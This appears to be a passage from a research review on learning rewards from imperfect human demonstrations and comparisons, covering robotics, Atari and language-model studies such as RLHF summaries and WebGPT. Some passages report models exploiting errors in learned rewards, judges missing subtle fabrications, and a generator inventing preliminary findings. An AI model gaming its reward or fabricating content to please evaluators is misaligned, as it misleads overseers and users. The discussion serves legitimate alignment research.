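The short-sighted judge multiplies the reward from each step by 0.9 for every step that follows it in the clip. In a clip of 50 steps, the last ten carry about 65% of the total weight. The judge could therefore prefer a robot that lies on the ground and gets up at the end to one that walks well for 40 steps and then stumbles.

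Lee and colleagues tested two algorithms that learn a reward from comparisons while the policy is training. Both did fairly well with the perfect judge and with the judges that skipped pairs or called them equal, but often did badly with the noisy and mistaken ones. In the task with a four-legged robot, the judges that skipped pairs or called them equal were more useful than the perfect judge. Forcing a choice between two nearly identical clips may teach the algorithm a distinction that doesn't matter.

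Only the short-sighted judge makes a systematic error. The mistaken judge is wrong at random, so asking it about more pairs would gradually correct the result. None of the simulated judges has a false belief about what happened in a clip, whereas the evaluators of the hovering robot hand did. The researchers acknowledge that each judge alone may not match real people, and suggest combining several flaws.

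Results with human judges are often close to those with simulated ones. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, introduced R4, which learns a reward from ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". Eight people rated clips of one or both of two simulated robots, Reacher (an arm that has to touch a target) and Hopper. The researchers trained five rewards from 100 ratings per person, then trained a new policy on each reward. On Reacher, simulated ratings led to slightly better policies than human ratings did.

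The people rated clips differently from the simulated judge. They used from 4 to 12 rating levels, sometimes gave a level to only one clip, and often gave different ratings to clips with nearly the same true return. Kharyal and colleagues see this as a sign that people notice qualities the true return leaves out. If so, testing the policy on true return counts a real preference as an error.

The instructions may have narrowed the gap. Participants read that a good Reacher run is slow and controlled and stays near the target, and that several hops are better than one. Six of the eight also gave their field as machine learning, reinforcement learning or artificial intelligence. People who had to decide for themselves what counts as good might have disagreed more with the score. Still, R4 did better than an earlier rating method whether the ratings were human or simulated.

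Other comparisons are mixed. The method in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) scored an average of 78.6 with a simulated judge and 75.5 with people. The whole drop came from two of the seven datasets, both for a walking robot. On one of them, the score fell from 108.1 to 90.8. *Uni-RLHF* (2024) reports that judgements by crowd workers were competitive with simulated ones in most of its tasks. But in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023), one of the rival methods did much worse with a simulated judge than with people. Results with a perfect simulated judge are therefore not always an upper limit on what a method can achieve with people.

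According to a review that Kharyal and colleagues cite, fewer than half of the preference-learning algorithms published from 2012 to 2024 were tested on people other than their authors.

### Why not simulate a realistic person?

Chan and colleagues explain why it is difficult to make simulated demonstrations more realistic by giving the simulated person all the usual human flaws. People have a mixture of biases, and psychologists have probably not discovered all of them. An experimenter who wants to check the simulation against a real person also cannot observe what that person truly wants.

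Asking people about their goals doesn't reliably reveal them, because the answers, like their behaviour, may be biased. Someone embarrassed about being cautious, for example, might say they care mostly about speed. Suppose an experimenter tests whether a learner can predict people's stated goals from their recorded behaviour. To correct for bias in the stated goals, the experimenter would need the same model of human bias that the test was meant to check.

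Matching the person's behaviour isn't enough either. The earlier record of 15 choices of B and 5 of A fits two simulated people equally well: one who values B but occasionally slips, and one who values A but usually picks B out of habit. A learner that assumes noisy rationality picks B every time in either case. It does better than the first person, earning 1 per choice to their average of 0.75, but worse than the second. The result therefore depends on which simulated person the experimenter chooses to build, and no amount of data of this kind can show which choice was right.

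Giving people a goal can reduce the problem. Someone who plays a game for points still makes human mistakes, but the experimenter can measure the score they are pursuing. A clone of such players, like the one Hong and colleagues made for Lunar Lander, can reproduce mistakes that nobody has identified. But a clone that sees only the current state will not reproduce behaviour that depended on the players' memory.

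Kingetsu and colleagues' adjusted program was about as fast as a person, and the pretrained model predicted its actions as well as it predicted human ones, but its runs were still much worse for training. A simulated person could likewise match real people on everything an experimenter thought to measure and still give misleading results.

### What would settle the question?

A decisive experiment would change where the mistakes come from and keep everything else the same. It would have to hold fixed:

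- the task, the starting positions and the true score;
- the controls, the information on the screen, the time limit and the rule for ending a run;
- the number and length of the demonstrations, their average score and how widely the scores vary;
- the learning algorithm, the amount of practice and the effort spent on choosing settings.

The settings for human and simulated demonstrations should be free to differ. Orsini and colleagues' results suggest that applying the settings that work best for the program's demonstrations to human data would put the people at a disadvantage for reasons unrelated to what their behaviour reveals.

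Existing studies meet only part of this standard. Orsini and colleagues used equal numbers of demonstrations but did not match the person and the program for skill, and only the person could end a run early. Mandlekar and colleagues graded their operators by skill but did not match them with programs of the same skill. Kingetsu and colleagues controlled the amount of data and the starting positions, but their program moved and gripped differently from the human operators and had the exact position of every object.

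In a game, an experimenter could match the scores by recording novices, saving a program at many stages of its training, and pairing each human run with a program's run that earned about the same score. The experimenter could create a third set by adding enough random actions to an expert program to lower its score to the novices' level. If a reward learner surpassed its demonstrators when trained on either set of program runs, but not when trained on the human runs, the pattern of human mistakes would be the likely cause, since all three sets would have about the same average score. The experiment would need many people, because one person's habits could otherwise be mistaken for traits of human demonstrators in general.

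It would also have to make people care about the score. Paying them per point would help, although some would probably still stop early because their result was good enough for them.

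## Have machines outdone real human demonstrators in games and robotics?

In some games and robot tasks, policies have outperformed the people whose demonstrations they learned from. In the Lunar Lander test, focused satisficing beat the average human pilot by 20 points but fell well short of the best. T-REX has produced larger gains over human players. Newer robot studies also report large gains, but most compare a policy after practice with one trained to copy the human demonstrations, and do not report how well the people did.

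### Novices on Atari

Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on recordings of human players from the Atari Grand Challenge dataset. For each of five games, they removed runs with duplicate scores, sorted the rest by score and selected 12, which they describe as novice play. They do not explain how they chose the 12. T-REX was given the runs ranked by score, but not the scores themselves or the players' button presses.

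| Game | Average human run | Best human run | T-REX |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Q\*bert | 439.6 | 875 | 6,869.2 |
| Space Invaders | 290.0 | 470 | 1,092.0 |
| Video Pinball | 2,864.3 | 4,210 | 20,000.2 |
| Ms Pacman | 818.3 | 1,360 | 550.7 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 1,275.0 | 2,600 | 0.0 |

T-REX scored between 2.3 and 7.9 times as much as the best human run in three games. In the other two, it did worse than the average human run. Both involve navigating a maze while balancing several aims, such as collecting objects and avoiding enemies. T-REX also scored zero in Hero, a similar game, when it learned from demonstrations by programs, so the failures probably come from the method rather than anything peculiar to human play.

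As in the tests with programs, the T-REX scores are for the best of three training runs. The Q\*bert result is weak evidence that T-REX learned what the players wanted, because the constant reward of 1 per step led to a higher score without any demonstrations. The Space Invaders result is more convincing, because T-REX had already beaten the constant reward there when it learned from programs, and it did slightly better when it learned from people. There is no comparison with the constant reward for Video Pinball, where a player will collect a lot of points just by keeping the ball in play.

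Space Invaders and Q\*bert also allow a rough comparison between human and program demonstrators. In Space Invaders, the human runs were somewhat worse than the programs' runs, but T-REX did about equally well with both. In Q\*bert, T-REX scored far lower with the human runs, but the loophole makes scores in that game hard to interpret. Two games are too few to show whether human mistakes make a reward harder to learn.

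### Crowd workers as judges

In another experiment, programs played the games and people only judged the results. Brown and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers read a short description of each game's goal, watched two runs side by side and chose the better one or answered "Not Sure". The researchers collected six answers for each pair and kept the most common one. They dropped pairs without a clear winner, which left 54 to 59 comparisons per game.

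The table shows how often the remaining comparisons agreed with the true scores, and how T-REX performed with the true ranking and with the workers' comparisons.

| Game | Correct comparisons | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, workers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Beam Rider | 63.0% | 1,332 | 3,335.7 | 3,457.2 |
| Breakout | 88.1% | 32 | 221.3 | 253.2 |
| Enduro | 58.6% | 84 | 586.8 | 0.03 |
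| Hero | 77.6% | 13,235 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Pong | 79.6% | −6 | −2.0 | −13.0 |
| Q\*bert | 75.9% | 800 | 32,345.8 | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 80.4% | 600 | 747.3 | 655.3 |
| Space Invaders | 84.7% | 600 | 1,032.5 | 1,005.3 |

With the workers' comparisons, T-REX beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games, down from seven with the true ranking. The two games it lost were Enduro and Pong. In Enduro, the workers were right only 58.6% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and T-REX's score fell almost to zero. This loss matters most because Enduro had provided the best Atari evidence that T-REX learns more from the demonstrations than how to survive.

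The workers did little better in Beam Rider, yet the policy's score rose slightly. An accurate ranking may contribute little in that game, since the constant reward beats T-REX there. A good score therefore does not show that the workers conveyed what counts as good play.

The researchers regard this as a pessimistic test. The workers had not played the games, and some may have clicked at random to get paid. Players ranking their own runs would probably make fewer mistakes. But T-REX has not been tested that way on Atari, because the human players' runs were ranked by true score and the human judges ranked runs played by programs. A novice teaching a household robot would have to give the demonstrations and also rank them, without a score to go by.

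### A table-tennis stroke

Chen and colleagues used SSRR to teach a Sawyer robot arm to hit a table-tennis ball with topspin. A machine fed every ball at the same speed and angle. The researchers guided the arm by hand through five strokes, and the balls barely cleared the net. They disturbed the speeds of the arm's joints by increasing amounts to produce the noisy runs that SSRR needs.

The table compares the five demonstrations with five strokes by a policy trained with AIRL (the imitation method that SSRR builds on) and ten strokes by the final SSRR policy.

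| Average | Demonstrations | AIRL | SSRR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ball speed (pixels per second) | 122.76 | 107.13 | 161.97 |
| Downward acceleration (pixels per second squared) | 318.99 | 331.04 | 363.57 |
| Learned reward | 61.83 | 73.73 | 86.26 |

The SSRR policy returned the ball 32% faster than the demonstrations. The AIRL policy was slower than the demonstrations, so letting the robot move by itself was not enough to produce the gain in speed.

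The paper also reports 40% more topspin but gives no calculation for this figure. The researchers measured topspin by the ball's downward acceleration, which rose by only 14%. The part due to spin probably rose by more, because gravity accounts for some of the acceleration and does not change. The 40% may instead refer to the learned reward, which rose by 39.5%.

All ten SSRR strokes in the comparison were successful, but the policy succeeded only 75% of the time overall. If each miss counts as a speed of zero, the policy's average speed falls to about 121 pixels per second, slightly below the demonstrations. The AIRL policy succeeded only 20% of the time, so SSRR was a large improvement on imitation. Whether SSRR also improved on the demonstrators depends on how much a miss matters, and in a real match it would matter a great deal.

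The researchers gave the demonstrations themselves and describe their strokes as suboptimal, so these may not have been their best. Guiding a robot arm by hand is also an awkward way to play table tennis. The policy was faster than their demonstrations with the arm, which may have been much slower than their play with a bat.

### When the controls hold people back

People sometimes know exactly what a robot should do but cannot make it do it. Li, Jain and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *When a Robot Is More Capable than a Human*. People picked up a cube in a simulator using a game controller that moved the robot's gripper along one axis at a time. They had to move it sideways, forwards and down in separate steps, although the robot can do all three at once.

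The LfCD-GRIP method learns a reward from the order of events in the demonstrations and ignores the actions. Every demonstration ends at the goal, so a state k steps before the end receives the value δ^k, where δ is slightly less than 1. The reward for each step is the increase in this value. With δ at 0.95, a state 20 steps from the end has a value of 0.36, and one 8 steps from the end has a value of 0.66.

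This works well near the demonstrated paths, but a shortcut may pass through states that no demonstration contains. An earlier version of the reward assigned those states values close to zero, which discouraged the learner from taking the shortcut. LfCD-GRIP fills in the missing values when the learner leaves one familiar state and later reaches another. For example, if the first is 20 steps from the end, the second is 8, and the learner gets from one to the other in 4 steps, the method treats the three states in between as 17, 14 and 11 steps from the end, so every step of the shortcut earns a positive reward.

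To decide which states are familiar, the method repeats each estimate with random parts of the network switched off. It treats a state as familiar, and uses its estimate, if the repeated estimates vary no more than they do for states in the demonstrations. Early in training, it still assigns a value of zero to most of the states in between, because its first estimates may be wrong. When the researchers removed this precaution, the learner failed to complete a simulated grasping task.

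The researchers trained a policy on 550 human demonstrations in the simulator and then ran it on a real arm. It picked up the cube in 12 seconds, while a clone took 100. The paper describes this as ten times faster, although it is closer to eight. It does not report how long the human demonstrators took, but the clone moved much as they had, so the policy was probably faster than a person using that controller. A person using their own hand would presumably have been faster than both.

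The task was also simple. The cube started in one of three places, the gripper always pointed down, and the robot received the cube's position as numbers, so it didn't have to find the cube in an image.

Further tests with programs as demonstrators help show what caused the improvement. In one maze, the demonstrator could use only a tenth of the learner's maximum acceleration and took an average of 264 steps. The earlier reward, without the filled-in values, produced a policy that took 113 steps, and LfCD-GRIP reduced this to 103. Most of the gain therefore came from rewarding progress and removing the limit on acceleration. Adding a penalty for each step to the earlier reward did not close the remaining gap, since those policies took 111 to 119 steps.

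The filled-in values mattered more in a grid where the demonstrator could not move diagonally. The demonstrator needed 32 steps, the shortest diagonal route took 24, and LfCD-GRIP averaged 25.2. None of the other methods improved on the demonstrator.

These results show that a robot can overcome the limits of a controller, but not that it can correct a person's judgement, because the method assumes that demonstrators choose the right goal and pursue it as well as the controls allow. A progress reward also treats the end of each recording as the goal, so it can correct slowness and detours but not stopping too early, such as leaving a door partly open.

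### Practising on a reward from human recordings

Larger robot systems use similar measures of progress. Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, started with a model that had already learned from images and text on the web. They trained it on recordings of people operating robots, both to copy the next action and to predict how many steps remained before the person reached the goal. The predicted number of remaining steps, d, supplies the reward:

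reward = d(before the action) − d(after the action).

Suppose people typically need 40 more steps to finish from one arrangement of blocks and 30 from another. A push that takes the robot from the first to the second in one step earns a reward of 10, whereas progress at the usual human pace earns 1 per step. The robot can therefore earn more by working faster than people do, even though the reward comes entirely from their behaviour. Ghasemipour and colleagues show that this reward also favours states from which people tend to finish quickly, which keeps the robot close to situations that people handle well.

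A simulated point that has to travel to a target illustrates the effect. The demonstrator, a program, visited five other places before going to the target. A clone reproduced these detours, but practice with the learned reward nearly eliminated them.

The real robots had to push one block to another in response to an instruction such as "move the blue moon to the red pentagon". They practised for about 20 hours, with one person looking after three or four of them. The model calculated the rewards and ended an attempt when it predicted that almost no steps remained. The person had to reset a robot only if a block fell off the table or nobody had rearranged the blocks for five minutes.

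Practice raised the success rate from about 62–63% to 87–88%. The clone succeeded about as often whether it learned from 20% or 80% of the human recordings, so collecting more demonstrations would have helped much less than practice. In simulation, practice that added 10% to the robot time raised success from 45% to 75%, while eight times as many demonstrations raised it only to 60%.

The robots also learned a skill that no person had demonstrated. The researchers replaced the blocks with an artificial banana, which appeared in none of the recordings and tends to spin when a robot pushes it in the wrong place. After about eight hours of practice on two robots, the success rate rose from 63% to 85%, and the policy had learned to push the banana at its middle or its tips.

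Most of this improvement is due to the inferred reward, since nobody scored the attempts or corrected the robots' movements. But the reward also relied on what the model had learned from the web. In simulation, when the reward came from a network trained only on the robot recordings, practice helped little unless there were many recordings. In a separate simulated task, fitting a peg into a socket, the cameras could not show whether the peg was fully in. The researchers therefore added a bonus for true success, so the gains on that task do not come from the inferred reward alone.

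All of these figures compare a policy after practice with the clone it started from. They do not show that the robots outdid the people in the recordings, who probably completed most of their tasks. An 88% success rate could be a large improvement on the clone's rate and still be lower than that of a person controlling the robot.

*ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) learns a reward from a small set of demonstrations and uses it to practise new tasks described in words. The paper reports that practice improved policies for real two-armed robots fivefold, but the comparison is again with the policies before practice, not with the human demonstrators. *Robometer* (2026) aims to make such rewards more general by learning from comparisons between runs.

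### Success labels and corrections

The robot company Physical Intelligence used more human help during practice. In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained robots to fold laundry, make espresso and assemble cardboard boxes. Their model first learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. It then attempted each task, and people judged whether each attempt had succeeded.

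These judgements define the reward. Each step carries a penalty of 1, a successful finish adds no further penalty, and a failure adds a large one. A second network learns to predict the remaining return at each moment. An action counts as good if the return that follows is sufficiently higher than predicted. The policy learns from both good and bad actions, labelled accordingly, and receives the label for good actions when the robot runs.

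An expert could also take over by remote control during some attempts. The system counted every such correction as good, whatever the second network predicted. The table separates tests with corrections from those without.

| Task | Human input during practice | Change from practice |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | Success labels | About 50% more successful folds per hour |
| Folding one T-shirt with the collar facing up | Success labels | 97% success, from a start where the earlier policy often failed |
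| Assembling boxes | Success labels and corrections | About twice as many successes per hour |
| Folding varied laundry, making espresso | Success labels and corrections | More than twice as many successes per hour |

The first two tests show that the robots could improve without corrections. But the researchers had decided that speed and success mattered, and people identified the successes, so the improvement did not come from a reward inferred from demonstrations. In the other tests, it is unclear how much the corrections contributed. Amin and colleagues say corrections help fix large mistakes but cannot reliably improve subtler qualities such as overall speed.

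An experiment could separate these effects by giving two copies of the same clone equal amounts of practice, one with human success labels and the other with a reward inferred from the recordings. Comparing the results of Ghasemipour and colleagues with those of Amin and colleagues cannot separate them, because the two studies used different robots, tasks and training methods.

The Physical Intelligence team want robots to become faster and more reliable than people operating them remotely. Their main results compare successive versions of the policy, so they do not show whether the robots have surpassed human operators. The robots may already have an advantage in endurance, since one made espresso drinks for 13 hours without stopping, which would exhaust a human operator.

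### Better by whose standard?

Successful folds per hour may not measure what everyone wants from a laundry robot. Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *CRED*, point out that some people would accept less tidy folding if the robot finished sooner, while others would rather wait for neat shirts. A policy that folds faster but less neatly than its demonstrator could therefore be better for the first group and worse for the second, even if both counted every fold as a success.

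A person's behaviour may also differ from what they want. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car to Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2017) found that people tended to prefer a car that drove more defensively than they did. They mistakenly thought the style they preferred was their own.

For these people, "better than the demonstrator" has at least two meanings. A reward inferred from their driving might favour short gaps and quick overtaking, and a policy that maximised it would outdo them at aggressive driving. As passengers, they would probably like that policy less than one that imitated them exactly. An experimenter therefore cannot treat a person's driving as a complete record of what they want from a car. Their driving was not necessarily a mistake, since someone can reasonably want a gentler ride when another driver, or a computer, is in control.

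Recordings can also be misleading even when people know what they want. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of someone teaching a robot to carry coffee past a laptop. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and passes the laptop at varying distances. The robot learns to keep the cup upright but goes too close to the laptop.

They extend the noisily rational model by giving each feature of a run its own β, which represents how much attention the person pays to it:

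P(run) ∝ exp(Σ β_i × θ_i × φ_i),

where φ_i is the amount of feature i in the run, θ_i is how much the person values it, and β_i is their attention to it. The demonstrations reveal only the product of β_i and θ_i. If the product is near zero for the distance to the laptop, either the person doesn't care about that distance or they cared but failed to control it.

Merker and colleagues tested this with 12 people and a real robot arm. They told participants, and reminded them before each part of the study, of four aims for the robot, which were to hold the mug level, keep it low over the table, stay clear of the laptop and stay clear of people. The researchers started with a set of demonstrations that neglected one of the aims, added three from the participant and learned a new reward. They then measured the true value of the runs that each reward rated highest, scaled to the range of true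 values among their test runs.

Participants who received no guidance gave demonstrations that lowered this value by an average of 0.018. Watching the robot's current behaviour first made little difference (an average fall of 0.016). When the robot named the aim it was unsure about, the value rose by 0.021. These changes are small, but they show that people can know all their goals and still give demonstrations that make the learned reward worse.

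The robot in the study always named the right aim, which would be harder in practice. The proposed method looks for features that vary unusually between demonstrations, since people tend to keep a feature steady when they are paying attention to it. But wide variation can also mean that the person doesn't care about the feature, so the robot still has to ask. The method also has to give the new demonstrations more weight on the aim that the robot named, because the person was paying attention to it.

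## Have language models outdone the people who wrote their examples?

Language models provide a large test with real people, but unlike in the games and robotics tests, the learned reward usually comes from people's comparisons of a model's outputs, not from demonstrations alone. In two early studies, models trained with such comparisons surpassed the people who had written their examples. Later work comes closer to the original question by inferring a reward from written examples only.

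A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to predict each token of the examples, which is behavioural cloning applied to text. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from training language models, argues that a model trained this way can at best match its demonstrator and "cannot reach anything you can only judge", meaning anything people can evaluate but not demonstrate. The chess models that outplayed the people they imitated are an exception to the first claim, because different players' blunders averaged out.

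### Summaries of Reddit posts

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models to summarise posts from Reddit, a discussion site. The models first learned to imitate the short summaries that users had added to about 123,000 of their own posts. Hired judges then compared pairs of summaries of the same post, and the researchers trained a reward model on nearly 65,000 comparisons, using the same pairwise loss as T-REX. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to increase the reward that the models' summaries received, with a penalty for differing too much from the model trained by imitation.

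Judges preferred summaries from a reward-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network) to the post authors' own summaries 61% of the time. They preferred summaries from an imitation model ten times as large only 43% of the time. When the reward-trained model had 6.7 billion parameters, the figure was about 70%. Judges gave 45% of that model's summaries the top mark on a seven-point scale, compared with 23% of the post authors' summaries and 20% of those from an imitation model of the same size. The imitation models did worse than the post authors even at a temperature of 0, the kind of setting that had helped the chess models.

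The judges were freelancers and workers from labelling companies. The researchers trained them, gave them regular feedback and dismissed those who performed worst. In the main test, the judges agreed with the researchers 73% of the time and with each other just as often. Length influenced their choices, and the trained models wrote longer summaries than the human writers did. After a statistical correction for length, the judges still preferred the larger model's summaries about 65% of the time. The correction did not cover other aspects of style, such as smoother phrasing.

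The Reddit authors were also easier to beat than people writing for the judges' purpose would have been. The judges looked for a summary that would inform someone who could not see the post, but the authors wrote for readers who could. Stiennon and colleagues found a similar problem with published summaries of news articles, which scored an average of 5.54 out of 7. The first three sentences of each article scored 6.23, and a model that had only imitated the published summaries scored 5.92. The researchers examined cases where the opening sentences won easily and found that many of the published summaries left out a key point, often because readers would already have seen the headline.

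The experiment also doesn't show that learning a reward was the best use of the judges' time. They spent thousands of hours comparing summaries, and the researchers could not afford to have them spend as long writing good summaries for a model to imitate.

### Answers found on the web

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) compared a model with demonstrators who had nearly the same task and tools. They connected GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to a text-only web browser. The model had to answer questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and quote web pages to support its answers. Contractors recorded about 6,000 demonstrations with a version of the same browser and made about 21,500 comparisons between answers.

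In the best system, a clone of the demonstrators answered each question 64 times, and a reward model trained on the comparisons picked the answer it scored highest. The system did not use reinforcement learning. Judges preferred the chosen answers to the demonstrators' 56% of the time, counting ties as half, and to the clone's ordinary answers 68% of the time. If preferences follow the noisily rational formula, these figures imply that the clone alone would have beaten the demonstrators about 37% of the time.

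The improvement therefore came from choosing among many attempts. A demonstrator spent about 15 minutes producing one answer, while the system wrote 64 answers for each one it submitted. A person who wrote 64 drafts and had a good editor choose among them would probably improve too, but a machine can do this far more cheaply.

The demonstrators and judges came from the same pool of contractors, and their instructions stressed similar criteria. The model also wrote in a style similar to the demonstrators', so the judges could not easily favour either side on that basis. The 56% is therefore more informative than the result of another comparison in the study, in which judges preferred the model's answers to Reddit's highest-voted ones 69% of the time. For that comparison, the researchers removed the citations and hired new judges, but the answers still differed in style, and many of the Reddit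 answers had been written with little effort.

The judges checked whether claims were supported by the quoted sources or were common knowledge, but did not research the facts independently. Nakano and colleagues warn that this rewards a model for choosing sources that seem convincing, even if they misrepresent the evidence as a whole. They also found that judges had trouble noticing subtle fabrications. The judges rated the system about as accurate as the demonstrators, so its overall advantage probably came from other qualities.

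### Rewards from written examples alone

A collection of good answers does not show what a worse answer looks like. Researchers who infer a reward from examples alone therefore usually train it, as GAIL and AIRL do, to score the examples above the model's latest answers to the same prompts.

An inferred reward may track who wrote an answer instead of what makes it good. *Inverse-RLignment* (2024) reduces this risk by comparing a model's answers before and after supervised fine-tuning, so that the model wrote both sets. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) creates bad examples in an expert's style by adding errors to experts' reasoning.

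*Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this kind of training improves on supervised fine-tuning, using 50,000 conversations from UltraChat, a dataset that ChatGPT generated. A 7-billion-parameter model that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning improved from an average of 59.48 to 61.03 on six tests of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness. A 1.4-billion-parameter model averaged 37.27 with supervised fine-tuning and 37.69 with the new method. Both gains are small, and each comes from the best of several settings.

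It is unclear why this method should help. Swamy and colleagues proved that, in a simplified version of a closely related method, comparing examples with the model's own answers has no effect on average. Suppose a model gives answer A 75% of the time and answer B 25% of the time, and training makes each answer less likely whenever the model gives it. Training reduces A's probability three times as often as B's, but each reduction for B has three times the effect, so the proportions stay the same. Only the push towards the examples remains, and that is supervised fine-tuning. Li and colleagues used a more complicated loss and collected new answers only occasionally, so the theorem does not rule out their gains. But the gains must come from such details, because the method has no more information about good answers than supervised fine-tuning has.

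*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) later tested the reward itself and found that a reward model trained on UltraChat identified the better of two answers more often than the model it started from. This suggests that examples can improve how well a reward ranks answers, whether or not training with that reward produces a model that writes better.

*Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (2024) tested a related method, DITTO, which treats a person's examples as better than the model's attempts. Participants chose writing tasks, such as an email to their academic adviser, supplied their own examples and judged the results. DITTO won 68.8% of its comparisons with other methods, while supervised fine-tuning on the examples won 55.5%. This is good evidence that DITTO improves on copying, because the participants were judging against their own preferences.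 It doesn't show whether DITTO wrote better than the participants, because they compared the models' writing only with that of other models.

In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026) inferred a reward from eight measurements of each answer, including its helpfulness, harmlessness, topic and length. They had 4,000 example answers, half for adults and half for children. After supervised fine-tuning, a small model beat its original version in 79.0% of comparisons, excluding ties. Further training on the inferred reward raised this to 85.8%. With 500 examples, the figures were 57.9% and 65.5%.

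The examples came from GPT-5.1, despite the paper's title, and a single language model judged the results. Another language model supplied the scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, so the reward also contained information from outside the examples. In a test with a different small model, training directly on those two scores won 75.9% of comparisons, while training on the inferred reward won 61.8%.

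Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, report much larger gains on some tasks. They trained one language model, the judge, to estimate the probability that an answer came from a set of reference answers. A second model, the generator, received that probability as its reward. The references contained only final answers, but the generator could write out its reasoning before answering. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from generators trained with the best judge on each task, and from a generator rewarded by an automatic check of correctness.

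| Task | Supervised fine-tuning | Learned judge | Automatic check |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Multiplying four-digit numbers | 0.5 | 94.9 | 93.8 |
| Arithmetic puzzles in code | 44.9 | 87.8 | 85.8 |
| Finding a molecule's chemical formula | 94.5 | 81.6 | 67.9 |

The reward probably explains only part of the difference in multiplication. A model that copies bare answers learns to state a product without working it out, whereas the generator could learn to work it out. Supervised fine-tuning did best on the chemistry task, where Bou and colleagues suggest that explicit reasoning matters less. None of these tasks can show a model surpassing its demonstrator, because no answer is better than a correct product.

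Their last experiment used abstracts that people had written for research proposals funded by the US National Institutes of Health. The generator received only a proposal's title and had to write a plausible abstract. People who had a biomedical doctorate or were studying for one then tried to tell which of two abstracts was generated and which was real. They were wrong 55% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. When the generated abstracts came from three leading models from 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, they were wrong only 21% to 37% of the time.

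These readers judged which abstract was real, not which was better. The training also has a limit similar to that of feature matching. The generator gets the most reward when the judge mistakes its work for a person's, so an abstract recognisably better than any scientist's would get less. Looking real is a poor measure of quality here because the generator had no research results to work from and made up preliminary findings.

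### Why checking may be easier than producing

Swamy and colleagues think that a reward helps in practice because a rule for checking a solution can be simpler than a rule for producing one. A learner can check a route through a maze just by confirming that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but to produce a route it needs to know which way to turn at every junction.

They tested this with summaries of Reddit posts. One method trained a model directly on pairs of summaries in which people had marked the better one. The other trained a reward model on the same pairs, had a language model write 25 summaries of each post, and used the highest- and lowest-scoring summaries as a new training pair. Both methods used the same starting point, update rule and number of training steps. GPT-4o judged the second method's summaries to be better, and their advantage stayed at roughly 10 to 12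 percentage points as the researchers varied the amount of human data.

Several other explanations fitted the results less well. Nearly tripling the number of posts used in the second stage barely helped, so the benefit did not come just from more training examples. A reward model much smaller than the model writing the summaries still chose about equally well, which suggests that judging a summary takes less capacity than writing one.

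If this explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when checking an answer is as hard as producing one. Swamy and colleagues created two such cases. In the first, the model wrote two-word summaries, and the reward improved its results by at most about one percentage point. In the second, they scored summaries by how many words they shared, in the same order, with a person's summary. To apply that rule accurately, a reward model would need the information in the person's summary, and a model with that information could write the summary itself. The reward brought no improvement in this case. The explanation also implies that the advantage should disappear with unlimited data, because the examples would then show what to write in every situation.

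These experiments used human comparisons, short texts and a machine judge, so they support the explanation less directly for rewards inferred from demonstrations. Bou and colleagues' results also complicate that explanation. On the arithmetic puzzles, the generator reached 71.8% with a 1.7-billion-parameter judge and 87.8% with a 32-billion-parameter judge. On some tasks, the judge had to be much larger than the generator to match an automatic check. This may be because the judges had to answer immediately while the generator could reason first, so judging may still have been the simpler task.

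Human judges cannot reward accuracy when they fail to notice a fabrication, and in such cases checking a text may be no easier than writing it.

### Learned rewards and automatic checks

Language models are now trained only partly with learned rewards. Bou and colleagues attribute recent advances in reasoning to reinforcement learning with automatic checks, which might compare an answer with a known solution or run a program against tests. Researchers adopted these checks partly because a model can learn to exploit the errors in a fixed learned reward. For tasks without such checks, such as reviewing literature or interpreting an experiment, developers still rely on people to compare answers or on a language model to score them against written criteria.

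Imitation often comes before reinforcement learning. In *What Broke & Why*, a search agent had to learn the right format from examples before it produced output that could be graded for reinforcement learning. A check and a learned judge can also be combined. When Bou and colleagues multiplied the two scores on the chemistry task, accuracy was 77.6%, compared with 67.9% for the check alone.

A model that outdoes people at mathematics or programming after this kind of training is therefore weak evidence that machines can infer good goals from imperfect behaviour. The automatic check defined success, and the human examples mainly gave the model a starting point. Researchers have tried to replace the check with a reward inferred from experts' answers, as in *Escaping the Verifier* (2025), but Bou and colleagues note that that paper's method remained less accurate than training with checks.

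The most direct evidence on the claim has to come from tasks that people can judge but programs cannot. The summaries and web answers are such tasks, and on them the models surpassed the writers by the judges' standards, with the help of tens of thousands of human comparisons. A simple test is missing for rewards inferred from writing alone. Researchers could mix DITTO's emails with the participants' own and ask the recipients which they would rather receive.

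## Can a learned reward be trusted under strong optimisation?

Nakano and colleagues' system chose whichever of 64 answers had the highest learned reward. Choosing from 64,000 would turn up higher-scoring answers, but some would score highly only because of errors in the reward. The same problem arises for any policy meant to outperform its demonstrators, because it has to behave in ways they did not, and the learner has the least evidence about how good that behaviour is.

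A policy that clones the demonstrations is less exposed to reward errors in unfamiliar situations, because it is meant to stay close to the recorded ones. Brown and colleagues' improvement theorem avoids this problem only by requiring the learned reward to have a small error in every state.

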